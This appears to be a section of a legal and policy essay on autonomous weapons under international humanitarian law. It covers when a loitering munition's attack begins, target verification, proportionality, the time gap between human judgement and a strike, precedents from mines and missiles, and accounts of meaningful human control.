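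Sari's main argument concerns the duty to verify targets, which he divides into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one assessed in the first three tasks. The Protocol requires verification of "the objectives to be attacked", which he reads as particular objects, not classes of object. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. Its appeals judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, and insisted on examining specific incidents.

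At 10:00 the commander can establish only that enemy air-defence radars are military objectives. The munition completes the verification at 15:30, when it senses the emission, compares it with the library and commits to this emitter. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify at activation. If only people may verify, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a view that neither the ICRC nor most states hold. Sari prefers to let machines do part of the verifying, provided they do it well enough. Jonathan Kwik, another lawyer he cites, thinks much of the disagreement about whether these weapons are legal comes from different ideas of how much an attack includes. Under the narrowest definition, which treats each firing as an attack, autonomous weapons are essentially impossible.

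Sari's dilemma is weaker than it looks. A commander who has good evidence that everything in the area matching the library is an enemy radar also has good evidence about the radar that comes on at 15:30, even without having heard of it. In the same way, a customs officer who knows that every crate on a ship holds weapons knows what is in the last crate without opening it. The general finding may be false, or out of date by the afternoon, and Sari notes that British practice requires staff to keep reviewing target lists as new information comes in. These are reasons to doubt many findings made at 10:00, but they do not show that such a finding could never amount to verification.

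His argument is stronger for proportionality, because knowing that every match is a radar does not tell an attacker who lives next to it. On Sari's view, the proportionality rule does not apply until there is a specific target, and he sees three ways to comply with it after activation. The weapon could send what it senses to a person, who would make the assessment. It could make the assessment itself, which current technology does not do well enough. Or it could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

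The munition in the example could do none of these. It senses only radio emissions, so it cannot detect the houses beside the radar or any risk to them. If the attack begins at 15:30, this munition is therefore lawful only if the commander already knew at 10:00 that nobody lived near any place a radar might be. The ICRC's reading would require the same knowledge. The two readings require different things of the commander only when the weapon has a camera or a link to an operator.

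### Cancelling, suspending and ending

How long a commander is under the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful depends on when the attack begins and ends. If a single attack runs from 10:00, the duty applies throughout the search. If the attack begins at 15:30, it lasts about a minute and there is nothing to suspend before then, though the commander could still have to cancel the planned attack. The ICRC infers from the duty to cancel that instructions issued before an attack are not enough, and that the attacker should keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible. Some states deny that this amounts to a duty of active supervision, because missiles that nobody can recall after launch would then potentially be unlawful too.

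Boulanin and colleagues suggest that, under the test of direct danger, an attack ends when the weapon destroys itself, runs out of ammunition, stops searching or is no longer active. If the munition finds nothing, the attack ends at 16:00. Interruptions are harder to classify. Suppose the commander has a link, orders the munition at 13:00 to stop searching while a medical convoy crosses the area, and lets it resume at 14:00. If this was one attack with a pause, the morning's assessment may still be enough. If a second attack began at 14:00, the commander presumably needs a new one. The same question arises if the commander adds a type of radar to the target profile halfway through. In either case, a sensible commander would reassess whatever had changed, but the law gives no clear test for telling a resumed attack from a new one, so a commander could choose the classification that requires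 less work.

### How much one attack can cover

A broad definition of the attack has the advantage of keeping the commander under the duty to cancel for longer, but it also means that a single judgement covers more strikes. Suppose one of the radars is an old set that adds little to the enemy's defences, and it stands next to an apartment block where a strike would probably kill twelve people. If the eight munitions make up one attack, the commander weighs those deaths against blinding a whole air-defence network and may find them acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs them against destroying one old radar. Extending the operation to several days or adding missile launchers to the targets would let the commander weigh the same deaths against even more military advantage.

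Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that attackers may judge military advantage by the attack "as a whole", and the United States takes the same view. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as those on one air-defence system, but says the whole must be "a finite event with defined limits". It also applies the proportionality test to each strike. The commander may therefore count what destroying the old radar contributes to blinding the network, but cannot excuse the twelve deaths on the grounds that the other seven strikes killed nobody. Unrelated strikes must each be justified by their own advantage.

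Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol sets a firmer limit. It prohibits a bombardment that treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. States wrote a similar rule into the 1996 protocol on mines, so they have already applied the idea to weapons triggered by their targets. If the commander's search area included a town with radars in three different districts, the commander could not treat "the town's air defences" as one target.

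Boulanin and colleagues leave open what this means for a weapon that can strike several targets in one mission. States might read the rule as requiring a person to authorise each target, or as permitting the mission if the targets form part of a larger, coherent objective. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the wording when the radars are in different parts of a town, because sharing a network does not make them any less separate on the ground. But a munition that dives only on radars does not flatten the streets between them, as bombarding the whole town would. The rule may not forbid the search outright, but it does require separate judgements about the three radars rather than one about the network, and a commander who does not know where the radars are can hardly make them.

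The limit applies only in concentrations of civilians, so it does not stop a commander from treating scattered radars in thinly populated farmland as one objective, even if a family lives beside one of them. It also has no time restriction, so a commander who respected it could still launch a search lasting a week, subject only to the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

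### Who selects the target

An autonomous weapon is by definition one that selects its targets, but the staff officers also made a selection the evening before, when they decided to attack certain types of radar. Sari describes how people select targets in stages in NATO's planned operations. The alliance's governing council approves sets of targets, staff officers collect information on candidates, a review checks whether each is a lawful objective, and the commander approves a list in order of priority. Just before the strike, somebody confirms that the object in view is the one on the list. A Harpy takes over the end of this process by finding a target of the type that people have chosen.

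The United States uses "select" for the weapon's part. United States (2020) commentaries on the Geneva talks' guiding principles describe one use of autonomy as selecting and engaging "specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of" at activation. The June 2026 draft text in Geneva draws a similar line by excluding weapons that people send against a "specific target or group of targets". Sari would use "select" for the whole process of narrowing down, then ask which parts people perform and which the weapon performs. This approach is more useful for questions of timing because it separates the choice of class, made the evening before, from the choice of this radar, made at 15:30.

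Sari starts from the ordinary meaning of selection, which is choosing between alternatives. The munition in the example does little selecting in this sense, because it dives on the first match without comparing radars. He contrasts it with a more capable weapon, modelled on Israel's SPICE-250 guided bomb, that would search for both air-defence systems and artillery, rank the ones it found and divide its strikes among them. That weapon would be choosing in the full sense. Using it might also trigger the duty to pick, from objectives that offer a similar advantage, the one whose destruction endangers civilians least. The commander could not complete that duty at 10:00 without knowing what the alternatives would be.

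The difference between a class of target and an individual target could matter in a criminal court. In 2019 the ICC, trying the Congolese militia commander Bosco Ntaganda, described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". If selecting means choosing a class of target, the commander in the example directed an attack at 10:00, but if it means picking out the individual object, no person selected the radar that the munition destroyed. The judges were dealing with a militia's attacks on civilians and had no reason to choose between these meanings.

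How much the commander selected also depends on how many objects could match the chosen type. If intelligence shows only one radar of that type in the area, choosing the type amounts to choosing that radar, and the commander could have studied its surroundings before 10:00. If there are forty, which one the munition destroys depends largely on which enemy crew happens to turn its radar on first.

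## The case for judgement close to the attack

If a commander releases a loitering munition at 10:00 and it destroys a radar at 15:31, more than five hours have passed between the last human judgement and the explosion, regardless of when the attack legally began. The proximity claim is that such a gap matters. In its weak form, the claim is that a longer gap makes the judgement worth less, other things being equal. In its strong form, it is that a judgement made too long before a strike is not a judgement about that strike.

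The two forms differ when other things are not equal. If only the weak form is true, an emptier search area or better intelligence can make up for a longer gap, and the commander's judgement may still be good enough at 15:31. If the strong form is true, nothing can make up for a gap that is too long, just as a surgeon cannot rely on an examination from ten years ago, however thorough. Some people want a late judgement on moral grounds, because they think somebody should consider each victim, but most of the case rests on facts and law.

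### Who has made the claim

Article 36 (2016) stated the weak form in a background paper for the Geneva talks. The group wrote that commanders base their judgements on information whose accuracy and relevance "degrades over time". It added that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of operation "necessarily mean reduced control". Article 36 (2015) had already said that an attack must be "sufficiently contained (geographically and in time)" for a commander to gather and assess the facts.

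Article 36 came closer to the strong form in a 2019 paper on target profiles. It argued that a person must make the legal judgement "sufficiently proximate in time" to the weapon's search for the judgement to be relevant and substantive. A judgement that is neither relevant nor substantive hardly counts as a judgement, so this implies a cut-off. But the reason Article 36 gave, that circumstances may have changed significantly in the meantime, supports only the weak form.

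In *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2019), the ICRC similarly says that combatants must make their assessments "reasonably proximate in time to the attack". It adds that assessments made during planning "must have continuing validity until the execution of the attack". An early assessment is therefore acceptable if it remains valid, which suggests that the ICRC sees closeness in time as the usual way to ensure validity. In a March 2019 statement to the Geneva talks, the ICRC also said that combatants must remain able to make these assessments "during the operation of the weapon system".

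In *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy, Brehm (2017) called for "continuous or at least frequent, periodic" human control over every attack, within limits of time and space that let people notice changes and adjust. An early judgement could meet this standard if someone kept renewing it.

None of these writers set a limit on how much time may pass between the judgement and the attack. Roff and Moyes (2016), in their work on meaningful human control, left open "how far away in distance and/or time" a person may be.

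### How quickly a judgement goes out of date

The factual argument has three premises.

1. Whether a strike is lawful depends on facts about the target and its surroundings.
2. Those facts can change after a person has judged the strike.
3. The longer the gap, the more likely it is that they have changed.
4. Therefore, the longer the gap, the more likely it is that the judgement is wrong when the weapon strikes.

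The second premise is easy to support. The ICRC (2021) gives the example of an enemy who is using a civilian vehicle when the commander launches the weapon but has stopped using it by the time of the strike. The attacker's own purposes can change too. If the commander wanted to blind the radar to protect an air raid at noon, destroying it at 15:31 brings a smaller advantage to weigh against any civilian deaths.

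The munition shows how quickly the third premise can take effect. Suppose that nobody is near any radar when the commander releases it, and that civilians then arrive near a given radar at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that somebody has come within *t* hours is 1 − exp(−0.1*t*), which is 0.8 per cent after five minutes, 18 per cent after two hours and 45 per cent after six. For the strike at 15:31 it is 42 per cent. If the enemy crew is equally likely to turn the radar on at any moment in the six hours, the chance averages 25 per cent.

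These are the chances that the commander's picture is out of date, not that the strike is unlawful. One shepherd near an important radar might not make the attack disproportionate, but thirty people at a roadside market might.

The chance depends as much on the rate of arrivals as on the time. The table shows the same calculation for an emptier place and a busier one, with invented rates.

| Where the radar stands | Civilians arrive, on average | After five minutes | After two hours | After six hours |
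|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Every 1,000 hours | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Farmland | Every ten hours | 0.8% | 18% | 45% |
| Edge of a town | Every ten minutes | 39% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A judgement made about the desert six hours ago is more likely to still be correct than one made about the farmland five minutes ago. The chance of a change reaches 18 per cent after two minutes at the edge of the town, two hours on the farmland and about eight days in the desert.

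The formula also assumes that people who arrive stay. Refugees who set up camp might, but farm workers go home. If each group on the farmland stays for an hour on average and only one comes at a time, the chance that somebody is there when the strike happens is 8 per cent after two hours and 9 per cent after six. It then stays at about 9 per cent, because that is the share of the time that people are usually there. So when changes reverse themselves, the third premise holds only up to a point.

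The age of the information matters more than the age of the decision. If the commander decides at 09:59 using aerial photographs from 06:00, the photographs are nine and a half hours old by 15:31, and the chance that somebody has arrived since they were taken is 61 per cent. If a rule covered only the time of the decision, a commander could easily satisfy it by deciding late on the basis of old photographs.

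### What a longer search adds

Even if nothing around the target changed, time would still matter, because a target profile never exactly matches the things its user wants to hit. Article 36's 2019 paper contrasts weapons that apply force to a "where and when" with weapons that apply force to a "what". An artillery crew chooses a place and time and hits whatever is there, whereas the user of a searching weapon chooses a type of target and the weapon determines where and when to strike.

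The profile always covers some things that the user did not intend. A common anti-vehicle mine explodes under a weight of about 150 kilograms, and researchers at Loughborough University found that a child can easily press down harder than that while skipping.

The longer a weapon searches, the more objects it detects, and the more likely it is that an unintended one matches its target profile. Suppose that 20 civilian lorries an hour pass a weapon looking for troop carriers, and that its sensors mistake one in every 1,000 lorries for a troop carrier. The chance of at least one false match is about 4 per cent after two hours and 11 per cent after six.

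The length of the search and the gap since the judgement can vary separately. A weapon might lie inactive on the seabed for a month after the judgement and then search for only ten minutes. Another might search all day while an operator with a video feed reassesses the area every few minutes, so the gap stays short but its sensors still encounter many lorries.

Article 36 therefore proposed one rule for each. The first would require users to limit the area and duration of the search so that a commander can fulfil the legal duties. The second would require them to ensure that the search happens close enough in time to the legal judgement for that judgement to be relevant "to the circumstances prevailing at the time of an attack". Neither rule specifies a length of time.

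The group also suggested banning target profiles that change while the weapon is in use. A commander who approved a search for tanks has not approved a search for whatever the weapon later learns to treat as a tank. If the profile changes, the commander's judgement can stop applying within a minute, even if the surroundings stay the same.

### The law and the moment of the strike

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I ties the definition of a military objective to "the circumstances ruling at the time". The advocacy group Article 36 (2016) argued from this and related rules that no machine may attack a military objective unless a person has applied legal judgement to an attack on that objective "at that time".

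This inference is too quick, because somebody can make a judgement before the time it is about. A commander can judge on Friday that a school will be empty on Sunday, and the proportionality rule itself relies on forecasts. Article 52 therefore requires the commander at 10:00 to consider what the situation will be at 15:31, but not to wait until then. However, if there was reason to expect people near the radar in the afternoon, Article 52 does not allow the commander to defend the strike by showing that the place was empty in the morning.

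For some targets, the law may require continued checks as well as a forecast. The ICRC quotes a study group of the International Law Association, which warned in 2017 that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". This argument is persuasive for a hotel that houses troops this week, because somebody has to keep checking whether the troops are still there. It adds little for an air-defence radar, which remains a military objective whether or not anyone checks.

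The continuing duties in Article 57 make a better legal argument. The article requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack and to take constant care to spare civilians. The duty of constant care applies to military operations generally, so it covers the munition's whole search even if, as some lawyers think, the attack began at 15:30. If people alone can fulfil these duties, somebody should be able to notice a problem and act on it throughout the search.

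However, the duties require only what is feasible, and nobody can recall a shell in flight. They also support judging again before the strike, rather than delaying the first judgement. A commander who assessed the area at dawn and kept watch until the strike would satisfy them better than one who assessed it a minute before launch and then stopped watching.

Supervising an autonomous system also takes more than a communications link. The operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so (ICRC, 2019). Adding a link to the radar-hunting munition would provide the means and perhaps a minute to use it. But the operator would learn only that a radar had come on. To see a family living next to the radar, the operator would need a camera on the munition or another aircraft watching the same place.

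### Judging a policy instead of an attack

The remaining argument is the one most likely to support the strong form.

1. The law requires a person to judge each attack.
2. To judge an attack, a person must know where or when the force will fall.
3. The user of a weapon that searches for its own targets knows neither.
4. Therefore the user has judged only a policy, such as "destroy anything in this area that emits this signal before 16:00".

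Article 36 and the ICRC both make points that support this argument, but neither draws its full conclusion. The ICRC's 2021 paper says that autonomous weapons shift targeting towards more general decisions, made with less knowledge of the eventual target, time and place. Article 36 (2016) warned that if militaries define "an attack" more and more broadly, human legal judgement could be "diluted to the point of being meaningless". But the remedy it asked for was boundaries on each attack that keep the judgement specific.

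The second premise is too strong. A captain who switches on a Phalanx gun as enemy missiles approach does not know which missile the gun will hit or where in the sky. The captain has approved a policy of shooting down anything that flies at the ship in a certain way, but has still plainly exercised judgement in defending the ship. For that judgement, it is enough to know what the gun could hit and that no airliner is nearby.

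The argument is also about how general a judgement is, which does not depend on how close it comes to the attack. A commander might study one bunker for a month before bombing it, and so make an early judgement about a particular attack. Another might release a munition to search a whole province, and it might find and hit a radar within thirty seconds. The second judgement would come much closer to the strike but be far more general.

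A commander's knowledge of a particular target goes out of date. On the farmland where workers come and go, the morning's check is almost no help after about three hours in predicting who is beside the radar. The commander then knows no more than someone who never checked but knows how often people visit such places. The commander's judgement is now about the district in general, so the strong form has some truth to it.

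General knowledge can still be good enough to act on. Knowing that people visit a stretch of desert for one hour in every 10,000 protects civilians better than a recent photograph of a busy farm. The strong form holds without qualification only when general knowledge is no longer useful either. A soldier who laid a mine in 1943 made no judgement about the death of a farmer who trod on it in 1990, because the soldier knew nothing relevant to who would be using the field by then.

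### The ICRC's limits on duration and supervision

The ICRC would deal with early judgement mainly by limiting what the weapon can do afterwards. Its 2021 paper says that events are more likely to overtake the user's assessment when the target's legal status can change quickly, the search is longer or covers a larger area, the weapon can strike more often, or the surroundings are busier. The ICRC recommends limits on duration, area and scale "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to deactivate them in time.

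In support, the ICRC pointed to existing practice, in which most autonomous weapons select their own targets only for short periods and under supervision. But much of this practice involves guns and interceptors that defend ships, bases and tanks, and their users lose little by keeping engagements short and an operator present. The same paper lists the advantages that proponents see in autonomy, including denying an enemy access to an area without constant monitoring and continuing an attack when the enemy jams communications. Limiting duration and requiring supervision would remove much of that value, so armed forces may be less willing to accept these rules for weapons that search for targets behind enemy lines.

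In its 2025 paper, the ICRC bases such limits on its view that, when activating a weapon, the user must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is feasible only if few outcomes are possible.

This argument does not require a late judgement. The ICRC treats an attack as starting at activation, so an assessment made then is on time by definition. A longer search still gives the user more to assess. Cutting the munition's search from 20 by 20 kilometres and six hours to 5 by 5 kilometres and half an hour reduces the combinations of square kilometre and hour from 2,400 to 12.5. Halving the duration halves this number, while halving each side of the area divides it by four, so a commander with too much to assess may do better to shrink the area.

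For weapons that nobody can deactivate, the ICRC wants a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup that stops the weapon from operating once it no longer serves its purpose. Such a backup limits how long the commander's judgement stays in effect, even if the commander forgets about the weapon or loses contact with it.

Nobody could meet the standard of "any and all possible strikes" if it were taken literally, because a family might wander into even the emptiest desert. The reference to reasonably foreseeable changes makes the standard workable, but it does not settle how unlikely an event must be before the user can disregard it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint SIPRI and ICRC study, also recommended limits on time and space, and held that the user needs "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. How long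 a commander can keep that level of confidence depends on the place.

### From a limit to a number

Rearranging the formula shows that if civilians arrive at a rate *r* per hour and the commander will accept a chance *p* that at least one has arrived, a judgement stays valid for −ln(1 − *p*)/*r* hours. With *p* at 5 per cent, that is 31 minutes for the farmland, about two days for the desert and 31 seconds for the edge of the town. If the commander will accept only 1 per cent, the farmland figure falls to six minutes.

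The law does not supply the acceptable chance that civilians will enter the search area, or the rate at which they arrive. The acceptable chance presumably depends on how many people might come and how much the target matters, as with any other risk to civilians. The commander has to estimate the rate, perhaps from a few days of surveillance, and a nearby battle could change it within an hour by driving people out of their homes. Without an estimate of the rate, nobody can know that a long search is acceptable. This is a good reason to keep searches short in unfamiliar places, but it does not establish how many minutes a search may last.

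The factual argument also supports the need for fresh information more directly than the need for fresh *human* judgement. If a munition had a camera that detected nine arrivals in ten, and held its fire whenever it detected people, the 45 per cent chance of striking with unexpected civilians present would fall to about 4.5 per cent without anyone reassessing the attack. Article 36 opposes relying on such features, arguing that they would shift the burden onto civilians to look like civilians to a sensor, and that commanders would feel free to use force in more places. It suggested that users should have to make their legal judgements as though the weapon would not avoid civilians.

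That is sensible for an untested sensor, and it guards against commanders using the feature to justify longer searches. But if the sensor has passed realistic tests, it would require commanders to ignore good evidence about how many people an attack is likely to kill. Anyone who insists on a person even then must also hold that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful.

States could still choose a single time limit because, like a speed limit, it is easy to check. But a limit of thirty minutes would allow a search at the edge of the town when the chance that civilians have arrived is 95 per cent, and forbid one in the desert when the chance is 0.05 per cent. A better rule would require whoever authorises a search to set an expiry time for that particular place, and require the weapon to switch itself off at that time.

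## The case for judgement made in advance

An expiry time for each search would still let a commander judge an attack hours before it happens. Armed forces have long used weapons that explode hours, weeks or even years after anybody last considered the attack, and the law restricts most of these weapons without banning them. If a sailor may lay a mine in March that sinks a warship in June, it seems arbitrary to object when a commander launches a munition at 10:00 that destroys a radar at 15:31.

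### Weapons that outlast the decision to use them

A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs almost two hours to cover 1,600 kilometres. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers a child who walks into the target building while the missile is in the air and is killed. Devitt writes that for most of the history of long-distance weapons, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because whoever fired did the best they could with what they knew. The legal limits apply mostly before launch, because some weapons cannot be recalled after it.

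Delayed-action munitions are designed to explode some time after the decision to use them. An engineer who sets a charge under a railway bridge to go off at three in the morning knows exactly where and when it will explode, and may have chosen the hour because no train is due, in which case the delay protects civilians. The 1996 protocol on mines covers timed devices that soldiers place by hand. In a town with no ground fighting under way or imminent, soldiers may place them only on or close to a military objective, unless they protect civilians with measures such as sentries, warnings or fences.

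Sea mines can stay armed far longer. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The treaty sets no fixed lifetime for mines that stay moored, but warring states agree to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time and, if they stop watching them, to warn shipping as soon as military needs permit.

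According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, these rules have never strictly applied in any war since 1907. They also cover only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure. The article still concludes that the treaty has influenced customary law on sea mines.

States have been stricter on land, where civilians are more likely to come across a mine. Under the 1996 protocol, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Most states later decided that even this was too permissive and gave up anti-personnel mines altogether.

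Planners also approve targets days before a strike, but NATO and British practice require staff to re-check them. Jensen cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of experts set out how the law applies to cyber operations. The manual interprets the duty of constant care as requiring awareness of the situation "at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage". In one of its examples, attackers have mapped an enemy network and are waiting for permission to strike. An operator continues to monitor the network and must report any material change to the commander as soon as possible.

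### How far the precedents go

These cases are a problem for the strong form of the proximity claim, which holds that a judgement made too long before a strike is not about that strike. Few people would say that a missile crew failed to judge an attack because the flight took two hours. But unlike the user of a searching munition, the missile crew and the engineer at the bridge can study one place closely, so their judgement starts out better informed.

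Sea mines are a closer match, since the person who lays a mine does not know which ship will set it off. The 1907 rules limit a drifting mine to an hour but set no fixed limit for a moored one, because the person who laid a drifting mine soon has no idea where it is. The same reasoning explains why a torpedo must become harmless after a miss. The treaty's strictest time limit therefore applies where the user loses track of the weapon soonest, which supports the weak form of the proximity claim but counts against any single time limit for all weapons.

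The fact that a weapon is lawful does not show that its users have exercised enough judgement. Armed forces already accept limits on human control, and Roff and Moyes list how far current practice should set expectations for the future among the matters for negotiation. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, observe that nobody has been able to abort a projectile attack "since the first time a human hurled a rock in anger". That is true, but the rock thrower did not have the option of a weapon that could be recalled. The duty to take precautions covers whatever is feasible, so it becomes more demanding as armed forces acquire weapons that they can redirect or recall. Anti-personnel mines are also a mixed precedent, because armies used them lawfully for decades before most states concluded that the harm was unacceptable.

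### Judgement over the whole life of a weapon

Some defenders of early judgement argue that the launch is only the last of many decisions. On this life-cycle view, people also exercise judgement when they design, test and legally review a weapon, and when they set the rules of engagement (a force's standing orders on when it may use force). Several governments, including the British, hold some version of this view. Hughes (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, describes four "layers of control". Political leaders decide whether to fight with autonomous weapons, reviewers approve them for particular situations, developers decide how they recognise targets and civilians, and users decide how to employ them in an attack. Hughes argues that if the people in every layer apply the law correctly, the weapon can do only what is lawful. Hughes also holds that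 machines will never be able to make some of the assessments the law requires, so people in each layer must take the key decisions.

Suppose a navy expects an invasion. It closes a stretch of sea, warns shipping to stay out, and lays a weapon on the seabed that will fire a torpedo at any landing ship it detects by sound during the next six hours. Years earlier, its developers had to test whether it would mistake a passenger ferry for a landing ship. To be 95 per cent confident that it does so less than once in 100 encounters, they needed about 300 trials with no mistakes. No commander can run 300 trials in the hour before launch, so some of the judgement has to be made early. Without test results, even a commander who thinks hard at the last minute is mostly guessing.

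But each of these people knows something the others do not, and perhaps nobody puts it all together. The developers find that the weapon confuses ferries with landing ships in shallow water, and mention this in the manual, expecting the reviewers to restrict its use. The reviewers approve it for closed areas only, expecting those areas to be empty. The staff close an area that includes a shallow channel, and the commander assumes that somebody has checked the ferry timetable. Each decision is sensible, but nobody has judged whether it is lawful to use this weapon in that channel on that day.

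Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar failure. Programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience with it. Although nobody intends misuse, no one both understands the weapon and expects to answer for its use.

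Jensen is more optimistic. He thinks his broad reading of Article 57, under which it also binds a weapon's developers and reviewers, leaves no accountability gap. He also cites Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms because they can work where prosecutors cannot prove criminal intent. Such an inquiry could well establish how the ferry was overlooked, and Hughes would add a new form of responsibility for weapons reviewers. But these measures deal with blame and reform after the ferry has sunk. Extending a duty to twelve people does not ensure that any of them performs it, and may encourage each to rely on the others.

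The life-cycle view is more convincing if the early stages supply evidence for a judgement that one person still has to make. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot should check that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do in an emergency, and its designers should make that check possible. Similarly, a commander must be able to learn from the developers about the problem with shallow water. The last judgement can come well before the strike, as long as whoever makes it has the results of all the earlier ones.

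### Enough information and enough influence

McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, proposes a different test. He argues that IHL does not specify any type or amount of human intervention in an attack, but that the people responsible must be able to meet their legal obligations. To do so, they need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour, and how it interacts with targets and surroundings, and enough ability to affect what the weapon does as circumstances change.

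Time is not a separate condition in this test. If the two conditions are all that the law requires, delay matters only because it makes information less reliable or leaves people unable to act on something new. Devitt makes a related point by comparing two archers, an expert who senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, and a novice who shoots without thinking. Even if their arrows spend the same time in the air, only the expert has meaningful control over where the arrow lands.

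The formula for how quickly a judgement goes out of date also applies to the closed sea area. Suppose the warnings to shipping work so well that a civilian vessel enters on average once in 1,000 hours, a rate of 0.001 per hour. The chance that one has entered after six hours is 1 − exp(−0.006), or 0.6 per cent. Like the desert's figure, this is lower than the farmland's after five minutes.

The type of target widens the difference. A torpedo in open water mainly endangers the ship it hits, so a ferry in the area is safe unless the weapon mistakes it for a landing ship. If that mistake happens once in 100 encounters, the chance of attacking a civilian vessel within six hours is about 0.006 per cent. A strike on a radar can kill people standing beside it even when the weapon hits the right target.

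But the result depends heavily on how often vessels enter. If the warning failed to reach a fishing fleet that uses these waters, a vessel might enter every 20 hours instead.

| Time since the judgement | Chance a vessel has entered, if the warning worked | Chance if the fishing fleet never received it |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 0.6% | 26% |
| Two days | 5% | 91% |
| Thirty days | 51% | Nearly 100% |

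If the commander is 90 per cent sure that the warning arrived, the overall chance of a visitor during a six-hour search is about 3 per cent, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that it did not arrive. Telephoning the harbour before launch would reduce the risk far more than launching three hours later. A limit on duration still makes sense at sea, because even the well-warned area in the table is more likely than not to have a visitor within a month.

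McFarland admits that it is hard to say how much information and influence is enough. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but in practice states tolerate missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines left unsupervised for long periods. He proposes treating the requirement as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for and responds to developments that would raise the risk of a violation to an unacceptable level.

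On this approach, a commander who knows the sea is empty may still need a way to stop the weapon, because an abort command may reduce the risk from faulty software and good information about the place does not. McFarland notes that complex software can behave in unexpected ways, that automated systems tend to fail in situations their developers did not prepare them for, and that a weapon nobody can stop may go on failing. If eight identical weapons share one fault, all eight may attack the wrong ships, whereas eight gunners are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

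### Advance control directives

*Meaningful human command* proposes that commanders put their decisions in writing where nobody will be able to intervene. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would describe the weapon and its weak points, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's aims and tolerance for risk. It would also set out who is responsible for what, and which records the weapon must keep for a later review. The commander who signs it would accept responsibility for what the weapon does. More senior commanders would have to understand it and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

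The signature comes after long preparation. Commanders work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts on scenarios that run at a speed people can follow. The simulation slows down a cyber defence that reacts faster than anyone can think, and speeds up an undersea patrol on which nothing happens for days. This lets commanders consider questions that an officer under fire would hardly have time for, such as what the weapon should do if it loses a sensor, or whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help people on a stranded ship.

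The medical comparison also suggests when a directive should carry little weight. A directive is less credible if the patient discussed it with a doctor only once, and it may be invalid if it was based on misleading information. By the same standard, a commander who signs after a ten-minute briefing from the manufacturer has not made an adequate judgement, even if the strike follows a minute later.

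An important difference between the two cases is that patients accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander accepts risks mostly on behalf of other people. *Meaningful human command* answers a version of this objection by saying that commanders also risk something, including lasting moral distress if the weapon does harm. This may make commanders more careful, but the people living under the weapon's flight path have not agreed to the risk. A directive can establish who is responsible for an attack and how much thought went into it, but whether the attack is lawful depends on what the directive permits.

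Experience with the medical version is also discouraging. The paper acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to produce the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition. It replies that an autonomous system is simpler than a patient, so its makers can restrict what it does, and that it will not deviate from its instructions. This is an advantage when the instructions are right, but the system will also follow them when they are wrong. A patient's daughter can at least tell the doctors that her mother never meant her instructions to apply to a case like this one.

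### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a more general account of how people can control something from a distance. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action if the process that leads to it would respond to strong reasons against it, and if they have taken responsibility for that process. People whose fear of open spaces keeps them from helping an injured stranger outside lack control in that respect, because even if they see the reason to go, their fear prevents them from acting on it.

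Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to weapons by treating the weapon as part of the process through which people act. They set two conditions.

1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If children were at the target, it would register them, and if the commander's reasons changed, its behaviour would change too.
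2. *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

The first condition requires more than a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that had learned to recognise tanks in the same way might perform perfectly in every test and still not be responding to the commander's reason for firing, which is that the object is an enemy tank.

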